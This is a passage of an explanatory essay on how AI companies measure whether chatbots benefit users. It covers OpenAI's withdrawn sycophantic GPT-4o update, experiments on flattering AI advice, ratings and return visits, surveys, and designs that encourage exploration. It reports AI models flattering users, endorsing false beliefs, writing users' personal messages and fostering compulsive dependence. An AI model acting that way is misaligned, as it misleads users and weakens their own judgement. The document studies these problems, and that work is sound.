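A company that doesn't want to read users' conversations can ask them to rate replies, or track whether they come back. Both seem to be closer measures of benefit than minutes of use, because users express an opinion when they give a thumbs up and make a new decision when they return. In April 2025 OpenAI used both to judge an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The results favoured the update, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

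### The update that passed its tests

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such ratings can favour agreeable replies. It believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

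*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many versions of the model, kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared those in A/B tests. The standout was a version that staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

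The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it praised users too extravagantly and pushed too hard to keep them talking. OpenAI says its testers worried about tone and style but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release, and it launched HH because users had responded well.

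OpenAI finished releasing HH on 25 April, and users complained almost immediately about its flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, even though it was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That is plausible, since praise can be pleasant at first but become grating when every idea receives it. But the people who complained may not have been typical. If most users went on enjoying HH, a longer test using the same ratings would have favoured it too.

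### Why a high rating can accompany a bad result

The April update also changed ChatGPT's memory and other features, so it can't show how sycophancy alone affects ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum, where users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that either defended or criticised their actions.

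The table shows how the average answers of people who got the sycophantic AI compared with those of the others.

| Answer | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| I should repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| The AI's replies were good | +9% | +9% |
| I would use this AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

The sycophantic AI made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, yet they rated it higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They described it as objective or fair about as often as other participants described the critical AI that way, so they may not have realised that it was flattering them.

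In the experiment with real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. People might have rated a fair-minded adviser above both versions of the chatbot. Nobody checked who was at fault, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had no reason to. The experiment with imagined conflicts avoids that problem, but its participants were judging a stranger's life. Both experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised or came back.

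Real ratings of Claude show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, used a language model to label 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations by whether they could disempower users. This meant leaving people with false beliefs, judgements that don't reflect their own values, or actions that go against those values. Even the most common kind of severe case, in which Claude could badly distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Risky conversations were more common when people discussed relationships or their lifestyle. In some, Claude agreed that a user was the victim of an elaborate plot. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and told the user when to send them.

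The researchers then labelled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of harm. Risky conversations also became more common in this sample over the year, though a change in who gave ratings could explain the rise.

Ratings depended on whether users had discovered a problem. The share of thumbs up was much lower than average in conversations with signs that harm had already happened, such as a user saying they instantly regretted sending a message Claude wrote. But it was above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and most of these users still held the belief. Ratings can therefore reveal harms that users recognise, but users who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

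This comparison is observational. People who ask a chatbot to settle an argument with their partner may rate replies more generously than people who ask it to fix code, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area. The researchers also could not see how users would have rated a more careful reply to the same message.

The researchers generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, then scored them with one of Anthropic's reward models. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not change the share of disempowering ones much. The trained reward model did not push Claude towards such replies as strongly as raw ratings might, but it offered little protection against them.

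### Inferring benefit from when people return

Return visits could improve on ratings if people eventually stop coming back to a product that doesn't help them. But a return shows only that the user expected the visit to be worthwhile, as the model of Kleinberg and colleagues implies. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta try to learn more from the timing of returns. They assume that a tempting session can draw someone back soon afterwards, while a useful one makes them more likely to return over a much longer period.

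They express this as a rate of visits, $\lambda(t)$, that jumps after each session and then falls:

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\left(m_i\,\beta_1e^{-\beta_1(t-t_i)}+u_i\,\beta_2e^{-\beta_2(t-t_i)}\right),\qquad \beta_1>\beta_2$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway, and $t_i$ is the time of an earlier session. That session directly triggers $m_i$ extra visits on average through impulse and $u_i$ through usefulness. Because $\beta_1>\beta_2$, the effect of impulse fades faster than the effect of usefulness. Each session's $m_i$ and $u_i$ depend on its content, so the company can learn which content has lasting effects and recommend more of it.

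Suppose time is measured in days, with $\beta_1=4$ and $\beta_2=1$. A mostly tempting session has $m=0.4$ and $u=0.1$, and a mostly useful one has $m=0.1$ and $u=0.4$. For either kind, 100 sessions trigger 50 extra visits, but the timing of those visits differs.

| When the extra visits happen | After 100 tempting sessions | After 100 useful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Within 6 hours | 27.5 | 15.2 |
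| 6 to 24 hours later | 18.1 | 19.9 |
| More than a day later | 4.4 | 14.9 |

A company that counted all return visits without looking at their timing would treat the two kinds of session as equally good, even though the useful sessions bring more than three times as many people back after the first day.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, enough visits reveal how much of each effect is present. Their method recovered the right values from simulated users, but it could not separate usefulness from impulse when the two effects faded at the same speed. It also needed far more data than one person produces. The test that varied the speeds used about a million visits by one simulated user, whereas someone who opens an app three times a day makes about 1,100 visits a year. A company could pool the records of similar people, as the researchers suggest, but it would then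 have to assume that those people find the same things useful.

Agarwal and colleagues did not test the method on real users. Allcott and colleagues found that social media use forms lasting habits, which is a reason to doubt the method's main assumption. If someone habitually opens an app on impulse and the habit fades slowly, the method could count those visits as a sign that the app is useful.

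People can also keep returning to a chatbot out of emotional attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm chatbot increased people's desire for AI companionship without improving their health. Sharma and colleagues found Claude users who kept returning compulsively after saying they intended to act independently, and others who feared losing a conversation with a chatbot they regarded as a partner. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and reported that some users came back every day for hours. We can't tell from these cases how often return visits go with harm, but the visits would have looked like strong loyalty.

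Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out long-term addiction, and warn that a company could raise its daily user count by making every session tempting enough to bring people back. A spokesperson for OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that return visits show ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". That is probably true of most visits, but HH also increased daily returns. In October 2025, an internal OpenAI memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

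Like a simple count of visits, the method undervalues a chatbot that does its job in one session, as Priya's did. In the formula, a session can add to later visits but never reduce them, so her session would get the lowest possible usefulness score.

### Using one trusted signal to interpret the others

Companies record many reactions besides return visits, such as clicks, replies and shares, and have to decide how much each one counts. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this for Twitter's notifications about tweets by choosing one reaction they trusted, pressing the "See less often" button, as what they call an anchor. They assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

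A simplified example shows how an anchor gives meaning to other behaviour. Suppose half of all notifications are unwanted and people press the button on 2% of the total. They must then press it on 4% of the unwanted ones. If people press it on only 0.4% of the tweets they reply to, and are no more or less likely to complain about an unwanted tweet after replying, the share of those tweets that are unwanted is

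$$\frac{0.4\%}{4\%}=10\%$$

A reply would therefore mean a 90% chance that the user valued the tweet.

The same reasoning can go wrong for clicks. Suppose people press the button on 3% of the tweets they open. Dividing by 4% suggests that three quarters of those tweets were unwanted. But people often open a tweet to find out whether they want it, which gives them more chance to press the button. If they press it on 8% of the unwanted tweets they open, only 37.5% of opened tweets were unwanted.

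Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with data on millions of users. Their model starts with a 50% chance that a user values a tweet, then updates it according to what the user does.

| What the user did | Ignoring that people click before complaining | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Stayed more than 6 seconds | 26% | 80% |
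| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

Time spent was good evidence of benefit here, once the researchers had modelled the button properly. A user can leave a tweet at any moment, so 12 seconds is a long time to spend on one. An hour with a chatbot is harder to interpret because it can include a useful answer, a wrong one and ten minutes of small talk.

The percentages rest partly on guesses. To estimate how people treat valued and unwanted tweets, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They checked that the results made sense, for example that a reply counted for more than a click, but not that they matched users' own opinions. They recommend using surveys to check this, and watching whether more people complain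 or quit after a change.

Choosing the anchor is the hardest part. The researchers rejected Twitter's "favorite" button because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Meta's engineers found a similar problem when people gave hearts to a chatbot's goodbyes. OpenAI says that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, which makes it a better candidate. But a user who enjoys being flattered won't press it, so an anchor based only on complaints would lead the company to count flattery as valuable.

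### Correcting ratings for temptation

Anwar and colleagues combine choices with ratings instead of trusting either alone. They distinguish an item's enrichment, $e$, which is what the user gains from it, from its temptation, $a$, its immediate appeal. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but the researchers assume that enrichment counts for more in ratings, because rating something takes more thought than choosing it. Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings:

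$$\text{choice}=0.25e+0.75a,\qquad \text{rating}=0.75e+0.25a$$

With two equations and two unknowns, the company can solve for enrichment:

$$e=\frac{3\times\text{rating}-\text{choice}}{2}$$

| Video | Choice score | Rating | Temptation | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 8.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| History lecture | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

People choose the gossip more readily and rate it slightly higher, but the lecture benefits them more. The correction reveals this because the gossip is rated lower than its popularity would suggest.

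Flattery is a problem for this method too. Suppose enrichment actually has a weight of only 0.4 in ratings, because people reward whatever pleased them. The gossip would then get a rating of 7.9 and the lecture 4.6. A company that still used the formula above would estimate enrichment at 7.6 for the gossip and 4.9 for the lecture, which reverses their true order. Cheng and colleagues found that ratings and the wish to return rose together, which suggests that this can happen with advice.

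Anwar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users and on films from MovieLens, a site where people rate what they have watched. The method gave users more enrichment than recommending by ratings or clicks alone. But the researchers assumed that temptation had no effect on MovieLens ratings, and had to simulate which films people had been offered. So the test shows that the method works if ratings reflect enrichment, but it didn't check whether they do. The method also requires the company to ask people how much they gain from whatever they would do instead.

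### Why companies seldom rely on surveys

Companies can use surveys to ask people about things that clicks and ratings show only indirectly, such as whether they were glad they spent the time. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, which draws on conversations with platform designers and product managers, reports that companies may use surveys to gauge the general mood but often don't use the answers to decide what people see. Designers worry about getting too few answers, getting inconsistent ones and annoying people with interruptions. They also have to choose between broad questions, such as whether someone would recommend the product to a friend, and narrow ones about a single post.

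*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports similar obstacles. It summarises a workshop of 18 people from industry and research, including representatives of seven large platforms. The participants believed that signals other than engagement had great unrealised potential, but named the quantity and quality of data as barriers to using them widely.

Ratings and surveys can draw very few responses. Users gave hearts to very few of Meta AI's replies, although giving a heart takes less effort than filling in a questionnaire. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version raises the share of users who are glad they spent time on the product from 50% to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, it needs about 9,800 answers from users of each version. If 2% of people respond, it must interrupt 490,000 users of each version.

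People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 users, half of whom are glad of the time they spent. If 4% of the glad users respond and 2% of the others do, the company gets 20 positive answers and 10 negative ones, and concludes that 67% of users are glad. Surveying a million users would reduce the random error in this figure but would not correct the bias.

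An A/B test helps if people are equally likely to respond in both groups, because the same error then affects both results. But a new version can change who answers. If it makes dissatisfied users close the app before the survey appears, so that only 1% of them respond, the share of positive answers rises to 80% although nobody is happier. Paying a small random sample to answer would produce fewer responses, but from a more representative group.

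Some companies have used surveys successfully. Pinterest asks users about qualities such as inspiration and relevance, and uses the answers to judge new recommendation models before launch, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. A chatbot company could run similar surveys after a random selection of long conversations. It would learn whether people felt well informed at the time, but would have to ask them again later to learn whether they still thought so.

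### Measuring what happens afterwards

The simplest way to get a more considered judgement is to ask later. A week after Tom's long conversation about eggs, the company could ask whether he would choose to spend the time that way again. The delay would also help people judge advice, since someone who sent a harsh message to a friend may have had a reply by then. Fewer people will respond after a week, and some will have forgotten the conversation. The company could remind them of its subject and length, though mentioning a diagnosis in a notification would create a privacy problem.

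When people use a product for a task, the company can ask them afterwards what happened. Hinge, a dating app, uses a feature called "We Met" to ask people how their dates went. Their answers are a much better sign of success than the number of messages they exchanged in the app. A chatbot that helped someone write a letter to a landlord could ask whether the landlord replied and whether the problem was solved. The outcome depends partly on the landlord, but such chance differences average out when a company compares large random groups of users.

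Measuring learning requires a test that people take without the chatbot, as the school experiments showed. The company should write the questions before it chooses between versions of the chatbot, and keep the questions out of the training data. Otherwise a chatbot could raise scores by telling people which questions to expect.

Breaks can show what the whole product does for people. Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants, and an AI company could do the same with its own users. It can't force people to stop, but it can randomly choose who gets the offer. Suppose 1,000 people receive it and 400 accept, while nobody in a control group takes a break. If the group that got the offer sleeps six minutes longer a night on average, and the offer affects sleep only by getting people to stop, the gain for those who took the break is

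$$\frac{6}{0.4}=15\text{ minutes}$$

Comparing the 400 who accepted with the 600 who refused would be a mistake, because people who depend heavily on the chatbot are probably less likely to accept. For the same reason, the 15-minute figure applies only to people who would take such an offer, and may be too low or too high for the rest. A break of a few days can also mislead, since people may miss a habit at first or switch to a competitor's chatbot.

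*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models interest as something that declines during long use, and proposes breaks to sustain engagement. A company could use breaks to sustain engagement without learning whether the time in the app, or the time away from it, benefited its users.

A company can measure a feature's lasting effect by withholding it from a random group of users for a year or more. Suppose a redesign sends fewer annoying notifications. Daily minutes may fall at first, which would make the redesign look worse in a short test, although satisfaction and retention might improve over the following months. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but that most platforms don't keep a control group for longer than a quarter. Small companies have few users to spare, and even a large one can run only a limited number of long tests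 at once.

A year-long test is harder to run on AI products, because a model from a year ago may be much worse than the current one. Keeping some users on the old model would deprive them of real improvements and mix the effect of better answers with the effects of other changes. The company could instead give everyone the latest model and withhold from some users only the features meant to hold attention, such as closing questions or a warmer personality. It would also have to measure more than use, because an AI companion that made people dependent on it would score well on retention.

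### Comparing the measures

The table lists the main options. Its entries for cost and gaming are rough judgements. Gaming means raising the figure without helping the user.

| Measure | What it captures | Delay | Cost | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes or messages | Attention, including failed attempts | None | Very low | Very easy, for example with teasers |
| Thumbs up | Whether a reply pleased the user | Seconds | Very low | Easy, with flattery |
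| Return visits | Expected value, habit and attachment | Days to months | Low | Fairly easy, with reminders or emotional appeals |
| Signals weighted by an anchor | How closely behaviour fits one trusted reaction | Minutes to days | Moderate | Depends on the anchor |
| Ratings corrected for temptation | Enrichment, if ratings are more considered than choices | Days | Moderate | Fairly easy if flattery affects ratings |
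| Immediate survey | Opinion at the time | Minutes | Moderate | Fairly easy |
| Delayed survey | More considered opinion | A week or more | Moderate to high | Harder, except where users remain misled |
| Test or task follow-up | Knowledge or finished work | Days to months | High | Hard if the company fixes the questions first |
| Random offers of a paid break | Effect of the whole product | Weeks | High | Hard |
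| Long-running control group | Lasting effect of a feature | A year or more | High | Depends on the outcome recorded |

A company that releases a new version every few weeks can't wait a year for each decision, but it can use the slower measures to find out which of the quick ones to trust. Past experiments are the right evidence for this, because comparing users with one another would bring back the problem that people who benefit more may also use the product more. If 30 earlier A/B tests included a delayed survey, the company could check whether the changes that increased return visits also made people more satisfied a month later.

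The version that scores best may have done so partly by luck, so the company can use one part of the data to choose it and another to measure how good it is, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes. The company would also have to repeat the check, because any quick measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target (Goodhart's law).

None of the slow measures would have stopped HH before its release. Staff noticed the problem in time by talking to the model and finding its tone wrong, but OpenAI overruled them because the numbers looked good. It has since said that it will block a launch over such concerns even when the A/B tests are favourable.

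## Should AI products be designed for exploration instead of engagement?

Ratings and return visits can mislead a company about whether its product benefits users, so the company could change its aim as well as its measures. One proposal is that an AI product should help people widen, test and revise their questions, and that its maker should judge it by how well it does this, regardless of how much time people spend on it.

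Priya would widen her questions by asking which painkillers to avoid. She would test an answer by opening the medical guidance behind it. She would revise a question after learning that it rested on a mistake, such as the idea that the drug would fix her heart rhythm. Under this proposal, Tom's chatbot should have stopped after its first answer.

### Where the idea comes from

The information scientist Gary Marchionini described this kind of activity in *Exploratory Search* (2006). He distinguished looking up a fact from searching to learn or investigate, which takes several rounds of searching, reading and comparing. Ryen White and Resa Roth developed the idea in a 2009 book with the same main title. In their account, explorers often know little about the subject, start with a vague goal and change it as they read. A search engine that finds the best page for a fixed query gives them limited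 help, because they also need to improve the query.

One argument for designing for exploration is that people often don't know what to ask. For *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu and Douyin. All 12 found their feeds repetitive, and nine wanted something different but couldn't say what. Four had tried the search box and given up. One said, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of."

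Another argument is that people value things they find by chance. The designer Paul Stamatiou, quoted in *The magic of browsing the web isn't quite gone*, recalls how search engines sometimes led people to an obscure personal site or forum that turned out to suit them. AI answers may make such finds less likely. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from around the world and found that AI results varied less than traditional ones in every category of information. The study doesn't show how often people made chance finds before AI search.

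### Do finished answers end the search?

Supporters of exploration also worry that a polished answer stops people from looking further, and records of Google searches seem to support this concern. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. They clicked on a search result about half as often when there was an overview.

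But Google doesn't show overviews at random. They appeared on about 18% of searches, and more often when the query was long or began with a question word. Many such questions have a short answer, and someone who gets it has a good reason to leave.

A randomised experiment at The Washington Post avoids this problem. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's site in autumn 2024. All of them saw the usual list of articles, and a random group also saw an AI answer above it, with links to up to five articles. In both groups, about 21% of searches ended the session. Readers who saw AI answers made 29% more searches and opened 6% more articles, although they opened fewer articles per search.

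Their reading also seemed to broaden. The effective number of topics (the number a reader would cover if they divided their attention equally) rose from 4.58 to 5.55. But Lee and colleagues counted every AI answer on the screen as information consumed, whether or not anyone read it. When they counted only the articles people opened, individual readers' attention was no less concentrated than in the control group. The experiment is good evidence that AI answers needn't end a search, but much weaker evidence that readers learned about more subjects.

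*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that also link language model use to more exploration by individuals. The link could mean that curious people use AI more.

### Learning from AI answers and from web search

People don't necessarily learn more by making more searches. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, they randomly assigned people to learn about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or web links. The participants then wrote advice for a friend.

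People who used AI spent less time learning and felt they had learned less. The advice they wrote was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like everyone else's. Price (2025), in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*, reports that 1,501 people rated advice from one of the experiments without knowing how its writers had learned. The raters found the advice based on AI less helpful and were less willing to follow it.

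The AI might simply have given people less information. To check this, the researchers gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*). The difference remained. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad attributes it to effort. People who use links have to choose, interpret and combine what they read, while a summary does this for them.

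The quality of someone's advice is an imperfect test of what they know, because a person who knows a lot about gardening can still put little effort into writing about it. Hedrih points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. If reading a summary made people want to finish quickly, they may have known more than they wrote.

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) found no such disadvantage for AI. They randomly assigned 194 people to use either a search engine or a chatbot to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments on both sides before and after their research, then explained their own position.

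| Average result | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Quality of reasoning (0 to 4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| How much people felt they learned (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Seconds spent | 329 | 479 |

Chatbot users spent 46% longer on their research and did about equally well. Given the study's standard errors, the chatbot's true effect could be anything from about 0.4 fewer new arguments to 0.8 more, which rules out a large loss but not a small one. The test came immediately afterwards, so it can't show what people would remember later.

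The two sets of results may differ because of their topics. Most adults have already heard arguments about school uniforms, so a summary can remind them of what they know. Someone who has never planted a vegetable garden has to build an understanding from nothing, and may gain more from working through several sources.

Two smaller pieces of evidence favour search or show no advantage for AI. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, found that language models reduced students' mental effort but also the depth of their scientific inquiry. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) had the same people use both search and AI, and concluded that richer conversations with AI may not yet lead to better learning. So a longer or richer conversation doesn't reliably show that someone is exploring a subject well.

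### Flattery and the wish to be finished

Mishra and Henriksen (2025) argue in *The Curiosity Paradox* that AI may encourage the wrong kind of curiosity. They draw on a distinction by the psychologist Jordan Litman. Discovery curiosity is the pleasure of exploring something new, while deprivation curiosity is the discomfort of not knowing something, which goes away when the person gets an answer.

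The argument is that people who want relief from not knowing tend to accept the first plausible answer. A chatbot gives them one immediately, in fluent, confident prose. If it is sycophantic, it also agrees with what they already believe, so nothing prompts them to keep looking. Each quick answer feels like learning, and over time they come to value finishing more than understanding. Good teachers interrupt this process by contradicting students and asking for reasons.

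Mishra and Henriksen support parts of this with other people's research. In one study they cite, people high in deprivation curiosity were more likely to accept false claims and to say they knew of things that didn't exist. They also cite Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophantic models were less likely to encourage users to consider other people's perspectives. But they present no data showing that using AI changes which kind of curiosity people have. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to different chatbots and measuring their curiosity before and after months of use.

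The argument also treats quick answers and flattery as one problem, though they need different remedies. A chatbot can disagree with the user instantly or confirm a mistake after ten minutes of discussion, so slowing down answers would not reduce flattery. Wanting to be finished is also not always bad. Priya's worry about her diagnosis is a good reason to look for an answer, and relief is part of what she gains.

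### Why a patient company can afford variety

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows that exploration can require only a tiny sacrifice of engagement if a company offers more than one item at a time and cares about the future.

In their model, a system shows a user two items in each session. Popular items have an average value of 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, with an average of zero across all users. The value of each item also varies at random from session to session. The user picks whichever is best at the time, or leaves, which has an average value of 0. If the two items have average values $V_1$ and $V_2$, the chance that the user picks one of them and the user's expected utility are

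$$\text{engagement}=\frac{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}{1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}},\qquad \text{utility}=\ln\left(1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}\right)$$

Showing two popular items gives an 84.5% chance of engagement and a utility of 1.86. Replacing one with a niche item lowers these to 75.5% and 1.41 for someone who isn't a fan. If fans are rare enough, a company that optimises only for engagement will never show a niche item, so it will never find out who the fans are.

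Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one niche item and one popular item. The system keeps showing this mixed pair as long as the user picks the niche item, and switches to two popular items the first time they don't. Someone who isn't a fan has a 9% chance of picking the niche item, so they usually see the mixed pair only once, while fans keep seeing niche items.

The table compares this policy with showing only popular items, when fans are very rare. The first column gives the weight the company puts on each session relative to the one before it.

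| Weight on the next session | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The policy reduces engagement by more than a tenth for a company that cares only about today, but by almost nothing for a patient company, which takes the loss once or twice per user and spreads it over many sessions. As the company's patience increases, the policy comes close to maximising both utility and engagement.

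The rise in utility is less impressive for the typical user. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a fan. For niche items to have an average value of zero, that person must value each one at 999. The fan gains almost 1,000 per session, which raises the average by about 1. The other 999 people gain nothing and have a slightly worse start. Supporters of exploration have rare, very valuable finds in mind, but the 53% figure depends on assuming that such finds are this valuable.

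The researchers also simulated a company that knows none of these values. It shows everyone a mix of items for a fixed number of sessions, then gives each person more of the type they chose more often. When few people like niche items, this approach also increased utility a lot while reducing engagement very little.

Besbes and colleagues assume in their model that people choose what is best for them, and leave inconsistent preferences for future work. This matters a lot when some items are hard to stop consuming. If someone can't resist videos about conspiracy theories, their repeated choices would look exactly like a fan's, and the system would keep showing them more.

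### Exploring a user's tastes or exploring a subject

In that model, the system explores and the user doesn't have to. It tries showing a person something different to find out what they like, then stops. After the first few sessions, nearly everyone sees only popular items. A person exploring a subject, by contrast, looks for facts and arguments they don't yet know, including some they may dislike.

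Google has tested a middle ground between exploration and engagement. For *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021), Minmin Chen and colleagues changed a recommendation system to help people discover new interests, and tested it in live experiments on a platform with billions of users. They linked recommendations that were both surprising and relevant to a better long-term experience. Besbes and colleagues cite this work as evidence that diverse recommendations improve retention.

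The Google team treated casual users becoming frequent ones as a sign of a better experience. That is a good reason for a business to invest in variety, but frequent use is still engagement. Someone who discovers woodworking videos may build a table or may just watch more videos every night. The experiments didn't measure what users knew, so they can't support the claim that exploration helps people learn.

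A chatbot could explore by trying jokes, diagrams and long explanations to find out which ones Priya responds to, or by raising a question about her treatment that she hadn't considered. The first approach might make its replies more pleasant without widening her understanding.

### Showing sources and asking for context

Visible sources are the simplest exploratory feature, since they let people check an answer and read further. But *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites a Pew Research study in which people using Google clicked on a source inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits. In one of Melumad and Yun's experiments, the chatbot gave live web links with its summary. Melumad reports that people had little motivation to open them and still learned less than those who used ordinary search results.

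The Washington Post's readers were more willing to open links. AI answers on its site raised the share of searches after which people opened a cited article by 14 percentage points. They had come to the site to read articles, so the links led to what they wanted. Someone who asks Google a quick question may see a link as more work.

Citing sources can also discourage people from checking an answer. *The Rise of AI Search* describes a large experiment in which adding links to AI search results increased people's trust in the results, even when the links were wrong or invented. A product could reduce this risk by showing the source sentence that supports each claim, so users can compare the two without leaving the page. The company could test the design by planting a few mismatched citations in a study and counting how many people notice.

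A chatbot can also help by learning more about the user before it answers. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people had longer conversations with a health AI, and found it more helpful, when it asked about their circumstances. Participants mostly ignored the questions in one version, largely because the chatbot placed them inconsistently within long replies. Participants' opinions alone can't show whether the advice was right.

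### Menus and branching paths

A blank chat box gives people little idea of what they could ask about. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, tested how much this matters with 362 people from New York and New Jersey. They randomly assigned participants to use menus and a search box, an AI chat, or both to search several thousand real events in New York City for one they would like to attend. To measure how much participants valued the event they picked, the researchers asked them to choose between a ticket and various amounts of cash, and gave one person in 20 what they had chosen.

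| Interface | Value of chosen event | Search time | Satisfaction with event (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus only | $27.93 | 2.75 minutes | 5.88 |
| Chat only | $24.97 | 3.57 minutes | 5.32 |
| Both | $30.44 | 2.91 minutes | 6.04 |

People with only chat took the longest and were the least satisfied with their event. They also valued it less than people with both tools did, but the difference in value between chat and menus could be due to chance. Chat mainly hurt people who were exploring. People looking for a particular artist, venue or team did just as well with it.

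Without a menu, people asked for the kinds of events they already had in mind, including some that the catalogue didn't contain. They also put their effort into writing requests and then often picked one of the first suggestions. Newer models did no better than an old one, but this is weak evidence about more capable AI, because the models only worded the replies and the same software always chose the events.

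Xie and Qi, who work at Xiaohongshu, designed Red-Rec, an AI tool that sits beside a feed of posts instead of acting as a conventional chatbot. After someone has scrolled through about 20 items, it offers to describe what they have been seeing, such as a feed that is three quarters food and fashion. It then gives three or four options to click, including more travel posts, less food or a complete surprise. It asks at most one further question and replaces 20–30% of the feed with new material at each refresh.

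In a laboratory study with 28 people, Red-Rec users explored an average of 7.4 content categories, compared with 4.1 for those who had to start a chat themselves. They also rated their finds as more serendipitous. Half of the Red-Rec users typed nothing, while the median chat user typed 73 characters. But a tool that adds new categories to a feed will almost inevitably raise the number of categories people see, and the study doesn't show that anyone learned more or kept a new interest.

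### Opposing views, saved trails and stopping points

A product could also answer a contested question with the best case on each side. Xie and Qi cite research by Drosos and colleagues in which short challenges from an AI to people's work, called provocations, restored critical thinking that ordinary AI assistance had reduced. Companies that rely on ratings may be reluctant to add such challenges, because people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred an AI that took their side.

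A saved trail would record the questions someone asked, the sources they opened and what they still didn't know. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a desk-sized machine, the memex, that would let people save and share trails of linked documents. Priya could take her trail to her cardiologist and begin with her two open questions. She could also stop without fear of losing her place, which would remove one reason to keep going late at night.

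A stopping point could be a short message that says the chatbot has answered the original question and lists anything still unresolved, rather than hinting at it as a teaser would. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, breaks annoy people when content isn't moreish, so the message should be easy to ignore. A company could test stopping points and saved trails by giving them to a random group and following up a week later.

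### Many people want an answer and an exit

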